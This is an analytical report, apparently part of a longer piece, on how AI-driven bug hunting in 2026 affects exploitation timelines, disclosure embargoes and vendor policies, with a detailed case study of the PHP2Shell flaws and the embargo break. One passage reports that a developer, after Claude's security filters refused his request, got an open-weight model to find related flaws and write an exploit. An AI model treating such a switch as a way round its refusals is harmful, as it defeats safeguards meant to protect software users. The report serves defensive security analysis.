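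The figures also end in June. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that the main AI search programmes started only in April and May, so many of the flaws they found had been public for only weeks or were not yet public. Attackers often take months to start exploiting a flaw.

Even if attackers exploit AI-discovered flaws only at the average rate, AI searches add about 13 exploited flaws for every 1,000 published. Attackers would have exploited some of these anyway, because they already knew of them or would have found them. The searches also prevent attacks when system owners install the fix in time. No one has published a count of how many attacks disclosure made possible and how many it prevented.

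### Time from disclosure to exploitation

The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity. Most of the change must involve flaws that had been public for more than a month, because the number exploited in the first 31 days was steady. This fits Google's view that attackers are making more use of n-days. The share of flaws exploited on or before the day the CVE appeared fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in early 2026, and their number fell slightly, from about 128 in an average half-year to 116.

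Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites a much more alarming estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, that the mean time to exploit has dropped to minus seven days. This doesn't establish that attackers often strike a week before a patch exists, as Czarniak concludes, because a few very early attacks can pull the mean below zero. For example, if attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days.

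The two measures also start from different events, since VulnCheck counts from when the CVE is published and Mandiant from when the patch is released. Mandiant's negative mean shows that zero-days are a serious part of what it sees, while VulnCheck's median better describes the typical exploited flaw. Security Affairs' *Google GTIG* reports that Google counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025. If those 90 are among the 127 flaws that Google says attackers exploited that year, only about 37 were n-days. The same split for 2026 would most directly test Google's claim that n-days drove the increase, but Google has not published it.

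Administrators cannot rely on the median of 80 days, because attackers move much faster on the flaws they want most. The first attacks on BeyondTrust's customers came within four days of disclosure, which is less than the week that Determinate Systems allows itself to address a critical flaw.

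## How long a flaw can stay secret before it is fixed

Attackers can exploit a published flaw within days, so much of the work of protecting users has to happen while only the finder and the software's maker know about the flaw. Keeping it private makes sense if attackers are unlikely to find it in the meantime and the maker can finish a fix before the disclosure deadline. AI has weakened both assumptions, and some maintainers now think secrecy is seldom worth the trouble.

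### The reasoning behind a deadline

If a researcher publishes a new flaw at once, attackers learn about it before users have a fix to install. If the researcher stays silent until the software's maker acts, the maker may never act, and users remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. As a compromise, the researcher can report the flaw privately and set a deadline for publishing it. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) describes this as an exchange in which the researcher supplies insight and confidentiality, and the maintainers owe a prompt response and public credit. Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go language, adds that companies used to answer such reports with legal threats. A movement of researchers who published flaws in full changed that, and the prospect of publication still pressures makers to meet deadlines.

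The 90-day deadline for disclosing a flaw is only a convention. Google and Microsoft clashed in 2015 over how rigidly Google applied it, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, after Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers whose fix was nearly ready.

Whether 90 days is safe depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. In 2017, RAND Corporation researchers studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. If the chance is the same every day, that is about 1.4% over 90 days, so waiting for a good fix adds little risk for users. If outsiders found half of all such flaws in a year, the chance would be about 16% over 90 days and 2.6% over 14. Shorter deadlines make more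 sense when rediscovery is more common, if makers can meet them.

### Independent rediscovery

Nobody has published an estimate like RAND's for 2026, but the rate has probably risen, because many people now ask similar models similar questions. Every day, kernel maintainers see two people report the same bug. Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE Program's forum that a company may find a flaw internally and have an outsider report it months later.

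In April 2026, Jacob Bachmeyer argued on the oss-security mailing list that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because the model will give a similar answer to the next person who asks. Willy Tarreau of the kernel's security team replied that he was increasingly doing so. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Obenour, 2026) quotes a message in which he wrote, "Embargoes now play against security." Tarreau argued that while maintainers wait, users stay exposed to anyone who finds the same problem. An attacker doesn't need the strongest model either, since a determined person can run a small one several times.

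Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, had started the discussion. In his summary of the replies, Stanley (2026) included the objection to Bachmeyer that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could trivially repeat a find is like saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. Stanley decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary. He also advised care with shared AI services when writing advisories or fixes for flaws that are still secret.

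Galea Curmi and Wilde's repeated searches of one program offer some evidence of how often flaws are rediscovered. Assuming both runs of a model found the same number of flaws, the second found 52% to 91% of the first run's flaws, depending on the model. This rate is very high, but it applies to searching the same 150 or so files with the same model and harness. The Linux kernel is far larger, and an attacker without a hint has to decide where to look.

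Valsorda argues that confidentiality matters much less than it used to, but he thinks attackers probably also struggle to work out which of a model's findings are real. That is a reason to keep a confirmed report private, because an attacker who reads it learns which of many possible flaws is worth the effort. Secrecy therefore helps least with heavily searched code, where others have likely confirmed the same flaw already, and more with a little-known library that few people have examined.

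### Clues in public code

Anil Madhavapeddy, who works on cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language, argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that attackers no longer need the details of a flaw. He describes a path traversal flaw that the trading firm Jane Street found with Claude Fable and reported to him privately in August. This kind of flaw can let an outsider obtain files from off-limits parts of a server.

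Madhavapeddy first asked his own copy of Claude to look for similar problems in the affected code. Its security filters blocked the request, but the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted it and found several related flaws. His agent also wrote an exploit for a test server in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly so that other developers could review it before the release. Review normally takes a few days, and the release follows within a week or two. About ten minutes after he posted the fix, his website began receiving requests that matched the flaw.

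An embargo keeps the details of a flaw secret, on the assumption that attackers cannot do much without them. He argues that an AI agent can work out the details itself from a rough idea of where to look. Such hints are hard to conceal, because a mailing-list question or an odd change in a forgotten branch of the code may be enough. If he is right, an embargo can fail even when everyone who knows the details keeps quiet.

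Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment in which Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them with the CVE description and 7% without it. He points out how much the description helped, but the 7% is also evidence that withholding it used to hinder attackers. Current models can find and exploit some flaws unaided, so secrecy presumably protects less now. He also mentions marimo, a Python notebook program that was attacked nine hours after its maintainers published an advisory, although nobody had published a demonstration of the exploit.

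The requests to Madhavapeddy's website are weaker evidence. Attackers have tried path traversal on websites for decades, and automated scanners still try it routinely. The timing makes a connection with the fix plausible, but nobody can tell from one server's logs whether the sender had read the fix. His own agent also started from a confidential report, not a rumour.

Even if someone was watching his code, the case is mainly an argument against posting a fix before users can install it. Doing so can also break a formal embargo. In *Vulnerability embargos are dead*, Jericho (2026) recounts how Hyunwoo Kim reported a Linux kernel flaw, nicknamed Dirty Frag, to the kernel's security team. Kim later published the details and a working exploit because the embargo had already broken. On 7 May, another researcher explained that he had seen the public fix and that others had noticed it before him.

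People could read code changes in this way before AI, but only a few had the resources to watch many projects closely. A model can examine every change as it appears. Tarreau recommends leaving unneeded details out of the messages that accompany fixes, then merging and releasing the fixes. Omitting the details hides a fix from someone searching for words such as "overflow", but a model can read the code itself, so releasing quickly is probably the more useful part of his advice.

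Google sends fixes straight to users through small, frequent updates to Chrome. Madhavapeddy points out that OCaml's developers cannot do the same, because they do not control the machines their software runs on.

### Fixes missing from released versions

Sometimes a public fix never reaches the release that people use. Developers usually fix a flaw first in a project's main code, where they work on the next version. Most users run an older release, so someone has to copy the fix into every release that the project still supports, a task called backporting. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searches for fixes that were never backported. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he said that he had found serious flaws of this kind in many well-known projects.

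The maintainers in these cases generally knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The public change often cites a GitHub security advisory number, which helped Nisimi find the most serious examples and would help an attacker just as much. He attributes most of the gaps to poor tooling and a lack of time. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so backporting remains largely manual. Some projects have a label that should trigger an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails.

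Nisimi says his scans have produced results "in the thousands". He doesn't say how many maintainers have confirmed, and some may concern versions that a project no longer supports. When a supported release lacks a backported fix, an attacker has more to work with than a rumour, because the existing fix shows where the mistake is and how to correct it. An embargo offers no protection in that case. The remedy is to check that every supported release contains the fix, and Nisimi's work suggests that defenders can now automate much of that check.

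### Reports that outrun the deadline

A deadline is meant to push a reluctant software maker, but it does little for one that is already working as fast as it can. ProPublica obtained a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting about its work in Project Glasswing. According to ProPublica's article, which Techdirt republished in August, a manager told engineers that they were in "a mad dash" because Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. A slide listed 90 critical and 141 important bugs that the model had found in April in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. To fix all 231 within 90 days, Microsoft would have to fix more than two a day in SharePoint alone.

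Microsoft found these flaws itself, so no outsider had set a date for publishing them. Volunteer projects receive most of their reports from outsiders, who may set one. Stanley's projects keep reports secret for at most 90 days, and *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described their processes as "bursting at the seams". At many projects, reports wait in a triage queue for part of the 90 days before anyone starts on a fix.

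Secrecy slows each repair. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, explains that maintainers cannot put a secret fix in their public code, so they lose the automated tests that run there. They also cannot ask the wider community to review or test the fix, and they must keep track of who knows about which flaw. Large companies employ teams for this and still make mistakes. Bressers therefore wants other projects to follow curl, which moved its low- and medium-severity reports to a public tracker in October.

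Bressers argues that if maintainers handle most minor flaws in public, they have more time for the serious ones, and users may be safer overall even if attackers exploit a few of the minor ones first. This argument does not depend on attackers finding the flaws independently. He admits that it is speculation based on his experience. He also expects companies to press volunteers for immediate fixes to any public flaw because their audits require it, and he reminds maintainers that open-source licences provide the software only "as is".

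### The case for keeping embargoes

Many organisations may have to act on a single fix. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026), Space Rogue, a veteran security researcher at the security company Semgrep, defends embargoes as agreements that let maintainers, vendors and defenders prepare together, though he concedes that they do not always work. He describes how his colleagues received about a day's notice of a serious flaw in November. They added a way to detect it to their product, wrote to customers and prepared their response, but other companies published posts about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

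For Linux, much of this preparation takes place on a private mailing list. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* lists twenty Linux distributors as members, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and Amazon, and four makers of other operating systems that are included when a flaw also affects their systems. Without advance notice, each would learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers and would then need time to build and test its own packages. To join, a distributor must normally have a record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw's publication, because early notice is of little use to one that takes much longer.

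Vegard, in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, had "no doubt" that such notice had made distributors' users more secure. Vegard benefits from the system, but the reasoning is sound, and faster attacks make it stronger. A distributor can start work on publication day and still finish first if attackers need a month to build an exploit, but it has to have its packages ready beforehand if they need only nine hours.

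Faster rediscovery is a reason to shorten the months of secrecy before a fix exists, but faster exploitation is a reason to keep the last few days, so that distributors can prepare to release the fix. A short embargo also leaves less time for leaks, though a coordinated release can still fail, as it did when the PHP embargo broke in October. Longer secrecy may still be worthwhile for flaws that few people have the means to exploit.

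The distributors' list already sets a short limit on how long flaws can stay secret. Openwall's statistics for early 2026 include an embargo of 11.7 days for a flaw in the cloud software OpenStack and one of 14.15 days for several flaws in AppArmor, which restricts what programs on Linux can do. The AppArmor embargo ran slightly over the limit because the participants waited for the fixes to appear in the kernel's main code.

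curl tested the list's rules in 2023 by publishing some fixes before its releases. The list's members considered a flaw public once its fix was public, so they would not accept an embargo for it. In *Pre-notification dilemmas* (2023), Stenberg responded that he would stop telling them about such flaws. The list now makes an exception for curl's low- and medium-severity flaws, although curl's new public tracker leaves it with little to do.

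### Disclosure policies compared

The policies below measure their time limits from different points. Anthropic and Google's Project Zero count from when they report a flaw, the kernel team from when a fix is ready, and the distributors' list from when the first message arrives. Project Zero's row shows the terms it adopted in 2021.

| Policy | Time limit | Extra time | If attackers are already using the flaw |
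|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 14 days if a fix is progressing | 7 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days if a fix is close | 7 days, with up to 3 more |
| Linux kernel | 7 days after a fix is ready | Up to 14 days in total | No separate limit |
| Distributors' list | 14 days, preferably under 7 | None | No separate limit |

Anthropic's limits are now much shorter than its original ones. In July, VulnCheck quoted a policy under which the company would share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first. VulnCheck thought this contradicted another passage, under which Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are consistent if the first refers to a brief notice and the second to a complete account, but a maintainer could easily have misread them. The 45-day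 wait was there to let users install the patch, and gave the software's maker no extra time to write one.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* now sets the limits in the table, and a patch still ends the waiting period early. A 30-day limit fits the evidence that others may soon find the same flaws, but most of the reports that maintainers had received from Anthropic by 22 May still had no known patch in early November. If the new limit had applied to those reports, Anthropic would have had to publish many unrepaired flaws or make many exceptions.

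Anthropic's policy permits exceptions "for various reasons", so the second outcome is more likely. The 14-day extension is for maintainers who are engaged and making progress as the deadline approaches. An overloaded volunteer who has not yet opened the report would not qualify and would depend on Anthropic's discretion to grant another exception.

Project Zero gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero waits until 30 days after the fix to explain how the flaw works, so that users have time to update. If the maker misses it, Project Zero publishes the details immediately. A maker does not get more time just because it has a large backlog.

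In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw. The aim was to alert companies that build on the product and would need to pass on the fix. One objection, based on Madhavapeddy's argument, is that the notice tells attackers where to search. The name of a large product is a much vaguer clue than the type of flaw or the part of the code, so the risk is probably small for an operating system and greater for a small library.

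OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended by default. The September version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), covers open-source and commercial software and includes flaws found by AI agents. An open-ended timeline gives overloaded maintainers more room, but it also removes the pressure that made deadlines useful. It works better when other people rarely rediscover the same flaw, and kernel maintainers describe rediscovery as not rare.

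The Linux kernel documentation allows a finished fix to be held back only to give others time to test it and coordinate a large rollout. The kernel security team releases fixes for publicly known bugs immediately, which would include a bug used in an attack that had become public. The documentation sets no deadline for producing a fix.

For flaws found with AI, the kernel's policy drops secrecy from the start, except for the reproducer. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that this rule arrived with Linux 7.1. Withholding the reproducer protects less than it once did, because a model that can find a bug from a description can often write a reproducer too. The rule makes most sense if attackers with similar tools have already found the bug. That is a fair assumption for heavily searched parts of the kernel, but other projects would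 need evidence that different people often find the same bugs before adopting the rule.

The kernel's embargo period is also hard to coordinate with that of the distributors' list. A reporter who writes to both at once starts the list's 14 days immediately, even if the kernel's developers need a month to write a fix. The documentation therefore advises reporters not to contact the list until maintainers have accepted a fix. Vegard complained that three mailing lists with different embargo periods confuse people who want to report a flaw.

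When an embargo on the list ends, the reporter must publish enough detail for others to fix the flaw. The reporter may hold back an exploit for up to 30 days, and Openwall suggests basing the delay on how long someone else would need to develop one. In the tests described earlier, successful models often needed less than an hour to develop an exploit for software without its usual defences, so a delay of weeks may now achieve little for easily exploited flaws.

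### The European Union's reporting duty

These policies are voluntary, but since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report a flaw in their products to the authorities once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. This applies to products already on the market too. Most of the act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

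A maker that learns of such an attack must send an early warning within 24 hours. Within 72 hours of learning of the attack, it must give general information about the flaw, the exploit and any protective measures. It must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also tell affected users.

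The act sets a deadline for telling the authorities, not for publishing the flaw, so an embargo can continue while the maker finishes its fix. However, more people will know about the flaw. In a 2023 open letter, security experts objected that governments would hold information about unrepaired flaws, which intelligence agencies could misuse and hackers could steal. The final law lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries' teams for good security reasons, which limits the risk of theft more than the risk of misuse.

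The duty to report applies only when a flaw is exploited, so the thousands of flaws that AI searches find do not trigger it just by being found. Far fewer flaws qualify. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws worldwide in the first half of 2026. There could be more reports than flaws, because one exploited library may be part of many companies' products.

Volunteers who publish open-source software without making a business of it have no duty to report, but a company that sells a product containing their code does. The act also creates a category with lighter obligations for "stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards have reporting duties to the extent that they take part in development, but they face no fines. The deadlines may still affect volunteers indirectly, because a company with 72 hours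 to describe a flaw in a volunteer's library will probably write to that volunteer.

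## The PHP flaws of October 2026

An embargo on two critical PHP flaws, which researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell, began to fail on 20 October 2026, two days before its planned end. Close to 100 companies were observing it. Most of the participants have since given accounts of what happened. They largely agree on the dates but disagree about whether one company was right to publish early and how much credit AI deserves.

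### The two flaws

The fullest account is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), by The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers. The first flaw, which the developers call the out-of-memory problem (CVE-2026-109618), could make PHP treat incomplete internal data as valid and corrupt its own memory. An attacker with no account could use it to run code on a server. Researchers did this with default settings when PHP ran inside the Apache web server, a common arrangement. In the other main arrangement, success also depended on the application's code.

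The second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, was a use-after-free error involving memory that had belonged to an earlier request. The researcher who reported it demonstrated remote code execution against one real application.

Both flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every PHP request involves. Changing this code can break older programs, slow PHP down, or require changes to many third-party extensions.

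### Early signs and a stalled fix

Calif begins its account in 2004, when Stefan Esser found the first remotely exploitable flaw in how PHP enforces its memory limit. He withheld his exploit because he considered the flaw too serious, but two commercial firms later wrote private exploits for it. In 2020, someone reported that PHP could run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, but the report attracted little attention.

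In 2024, the French firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years. The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 issues, 17 of them with security implications and three of those high-severity. While fixing one of the issues, a developer working for the foundation noticed the first signs of the out-of-memory problem. The developers thought an exploit might be possible, but nobody found a concrete way to build one, and other issues had a clearer impact.

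The security team drafted several competing fixes. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one broke compatibility with existing programs, another created a new way to knock servers offline, and a third required changes to thousands of extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so work stopped and restarted over several months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources.

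Calif gives a simpler explanation, that the bug went unfixed because nobody had proved it exploitable. The two explanations are compatible. Every repair had a definite drawback while the danger of doing nothing was still hypothetical, so a team that needed unanimity had little reason to settle on one. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024. This overstates the failure, since the developers worked on a fix but could not agree on one.

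### The reports of August 2026

Several AI searches of PHP came before the one that succeeded. Earlier in 2026, the foundation worked with the open-source security project Alpha-Omega to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, but the foundation does not credit that scan with finding either flaw. Calif had also looked for remnants of an older class of PHP flaw and found nothing that attackers could exploit by default.

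Calif began a new audit on 30 July as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. By 1 August its researchers had the first pieces of an attack on WordPress. They kept looking for better variants and found two that led to reliable exploits. OpenAI says Calif used its GPT-5.6 Sol model.

*Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) recounts what happened next, based on an interview with Dusch, the foundation's AI security engineer. Calif emailed him asking for an urgent meeting and had a small exploit running in a test environment. Once PHP's security team saw it, everyone agreed the flaw was real. Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake that day. The cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI added more on 18 September.

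The foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent of Calif's, but the two efforts were not entirely separate, because OpenAI had invited Calif into the programme and supplied its model. Wiz's report, which came 13 days after Calif's, is clearer evidence of rediscovery because, according to OpenAI, Wiz found both flaws independently. Several working attacks appeared within two weeks, after two years of intermittent attention to the problem had produced none.

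Three developers whom the foundation pays full time did most of the work on the C code. The same mistake could occur in many places, and missing one would have meant another emergency release. Distribution also took time, because the PHP project publishes source code, while most people install packages from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or other suppliers. The team helped coordinate fixes for old versions it no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts the team did not know, and Cloudflare and similar companies prepared filters to protect sites that would be slow to update.

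PHP released the fix 71 days after the first report, within the customary 90 days. Anthropic's current limit for critical flaws would have expired on 24 September even with its two-week extension, nearly four weeks before the fix.

### How the embargo broke

The table gives the main events of the last six days, with times in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Chainguard hears that a PHP disclosure is coming and finds the flaw itself that night |
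| 17 October | Amazon's decoy machines record an apparent attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's scheduled time for the emergency release |

Amazon's record of an attempted exploit is the earliest public sign that somebody outside the repair effort might have known how to attack PHP. Michael Tsai's blog post *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the attempt reached MadPot, its network of decoys, on 17 October, three days before the identifiers leaked. The sender may have learned of the flaw from one of the many companies in the disclosure group or found it separately. The attempt also does not show that the same attack would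 have worked on a real website.

The leak of the identifiers included an incorrect release time and a severity score of 10.0 (the real score was 9.2), but no technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person responsible did not know about the disclosure restrictions. The foundation brought its announcement forward and moved the release from 22 to 21 October. It decided against releasing immediately because distributors were still building their packages and many users would have had no easy way to update.

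Calif's video showed the firm's exploit working against several targets and revealed more about the flaws. Calif deleted it, but copies spread, and the foundation says this sped up other people's attempts to write exploits. The foundation examined several supposed exploits that evening and found none that worked. Dusch later checked some of the screenshots on social media and found that the exploits shown worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP.

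#### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard, which sells ready-to-run packages of open-source software, had received the fix in advance, like other distributors. It published the fix early, so attackers could study the repaired program for more than six hours before most users could install it. The foundation said the early release "disregarded weeks of work by many parties".

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised for the added stress but defended the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, summarises his three reasons: his company had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, much about the coming fix was already public, and other security vendors had confirmed attacks. Lorenc also says disclosure guidelines permit early release once attacks are under way, and that anyone, not only Chainguard's customers, could download the repaired packages.

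Nils Adermann, a board member who wrote the foundation's statement, replied that vendors had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit", with no confirmed success. Lorenc says he told the disclosure group immediately, but Adermann says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as exploitation. Amazon's record, and perhaps some of the activity Adermann describes, would qualify under CISA's definition, which includes failed attempts. That supports Lorenc's case on the wording of the guidelines, but less on their purpose. Early release is meant to protect people under attack, and most PHP users get their software from other suppliers. Barnes calls the decision a mistake, and he is probably right, because the coordinated release was only hours away. The harm may also have been small, since nobody has publicly shown that an attacker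 used the early packages.

Lorenc's first reason matters more for future embargoes. Chainguard knew only that something was coming in PHP. It gave a frontier model a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities and found the flaw the same night. A day later, the company received the full details and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report. This is Chainguard's own account, and its defence benefits if the flaw was easy to find. But if the account is accurate, it is stronger evidence than Madhavapeddy's for his argument that a rumour can now be enough to find a flaw.

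### Warnings, shutdowns and exposure

PHP released versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35 on 21 October. OffSeq, which tracks security threats, also lists patches for three older branches, 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. CISA, the FBI and the US National Security Agency urged owners to patch immediately. Some warnings included advice to take services offline until they were patched. Before the release, people had circulated temporary settings to reduce the risk. The PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard said upgrading was the only real protection, though the official advisory later included some temporary settings.

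Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to Greig. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out that the shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had arrived.

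News coverage often treated every site that uses PHP as having the flaw. For instance, the headline of CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* describes a bug "affecting 70% of the world's websites". The published figures measure several different things. In the table, the count of exposed instances comes from Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, and the count of breached firewalls comes from Corvin (2026), *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. The other figures come from Greig.

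| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 70% | Share of all websites that use PHP |
| More than 22.6 million | Exposed instances potentially affected |
| 5.1 million | Internet addresses that VirusTotal identified as running PHP |
| At least 758,000 | Addresses among those 5.1 million that reported a PHP version too old for official support |
| Hundreds | Websites that owners took offline on 21 October |
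| 24 | Firewalls that attackers breached in one campaign |

The first four figures measure how widely PHP is used and how much of it outsiders can reach, not how many servers are confirmed to have the flaw. A single address can host many websites, and whether an attack works depends on how the server is set up and sometimes on the application. The number of old installations is a better guide to the long-term problem. Cisco's research group Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never be patched.

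### Attacks after the release

Several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly afterwards. Cloudflare's chief executive described a huge rise in attempts, but *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers were having only "limited success".

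By the morning of 26 October, decoys run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that 171 of those addresses had gone beyond probing and were sending code to run. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on his own decoys. He had configured them to be easy targets, so his results prove that some attackers had a working exploit but not that it worked reliably elsewhere.

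On 23 October, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. It withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in through either flaw.

#### The breached firewalls

The first well-documented attacks were on firewalls, devices that control traffic into a network. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) covers a report by the security company Dream, which attributes the attacks to a Chinese group. The attackers used PHP2Shell to run commands on the devices, then used a separate Linux flaw, CVE-2026-46300, to gain full control. According to *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026), two of the 24 breached firewalls belonged to a body affiliated with the US government.

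Dream did not name the manufacturer. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026), Palo Alto Networks itself reported attacks on its firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) calls the campaign "AI-enabled". That term can cover anything from writing a few scripts to developing the exploit, so it is weak evidence of how much the attackers depended on AI.

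By 30 October, no WordPress site was known to have been compromised through PHP2Shell, although WordPress had been the obvious worry. The firewalls may have been easier targets because an exploit that works on one should work on others of the same version, whereas websites differ in their servers, settings and traffic. Dream recovered an exploit tailored to the devices, with separate profiles for different software versions. Some owners may also have been slow to act because they did not know their firewalls contained PHP.

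Websites may still have been at risk. Dan Guido, the chief executive of Trail of Bits, said his company had an unreleased exploit that worked against standard production servers in both of PHP's main setups. If so, a capable attacker could probably have built one too. GreyNoise, a firm that monitors attacks across the internet, had seen at least six successful exploitations by 29 October, but some may have been on decoys. CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that week and gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch them.

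The confirmed harm is therefore small relative to the number of exposed servers, although some intrusions may still be unknown. The interrupted services and overtime were also a burden, mostly on organisations that attackers never reached.

#### CVE-2026-115560

On 23 October, PHP published a follow-up advisory about another flaw that could lead to remote code execution, CVE-2026-115560. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) noted that it would get no emergency patch. Dusch considered it minor by comparison because it needed very particular conditions. The advisory recommended turning off one setting until the next regular release, which administrators who had followed all the temporary advice of 21 October had already done. Waiting was reasonable because a simple change protected the few affected servers and distributors had just finished one emergency release.

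### What AI changed

People had found the underlying problem by 2024 and suspected that an attacker could exploit it. AI-assisted researchers proved them right, which settled whether the problem was worth fixing. From 11 August, the foundation made the repair the top priority for all its security staff. People chose PHP as a target, remembered the flaw from 2004 and worked on every patch.

It is less clear how much the search depended on experts. Calif attributes its success to asking the right questions, and earlier AI audits by others had missed the flaw. Yet OpenAI reported the same mistake on the same day, and by October Chainguard needed only a basic prompt, although it already knew there was something to find. Expert knowledge probably helped Calif to be early, but it was evidently not the only way to find the flaw.

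The Next Web reports that OpenAI called PHP2Shell "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said frontier AI had found it before attackers did. The public record supports that claim, since Calif's report came 67 days before the earliest known attack attempt, but it can't rule out an earlier exploit that somebody kept private, as two firms did after 2004. Defenders also lost their lead, because attack attempts began before users had a fix.

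Calif is more cautious and presents its discovery as the latest step in a history that includes Esser, the 2020 bug report and the 2024 audit. The foundation's admission of indecision makes it even harder to call the discovery a simple victory for AI. If the security team had chosen one of its repairs in 2024 or 2025, users could have updated without an emergency. The foundation was asking companies for money, so it had a reason to stress its lack of resources, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its indecision.

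AI's clearest contribution was to show that the problem was urgent, two years after people first saw the signs. The same capability then made it harder to keep secret. The security team has begun to allow majority decisions, and the foundation says a fix stuck on difficult trade-offs would now reach its leadership much sooner. OpenAI has used the experience to draw up a five-stage disclosure plan. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan as leaving maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first. Such a rule can limit how many people know, but it would not have stopped Calif from posting its own video by mistake.

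## Repairing flaws at scale, and who pays and gets access

Calif's researchers had the first pieces of their PHP attack within two days of starting, while PHP's developers needed 71 days from the first report to release a fix. Gaps like this are common, because AI has reduced the work of finding a flaw much more than the work of repairing one. Technology companies now offer AI-written patches, free scans, engineers and money. They also restrict who can use their strongest models, to give defenders time to repair software before attackers have similar tools.

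### Why repair takes longer than discovery

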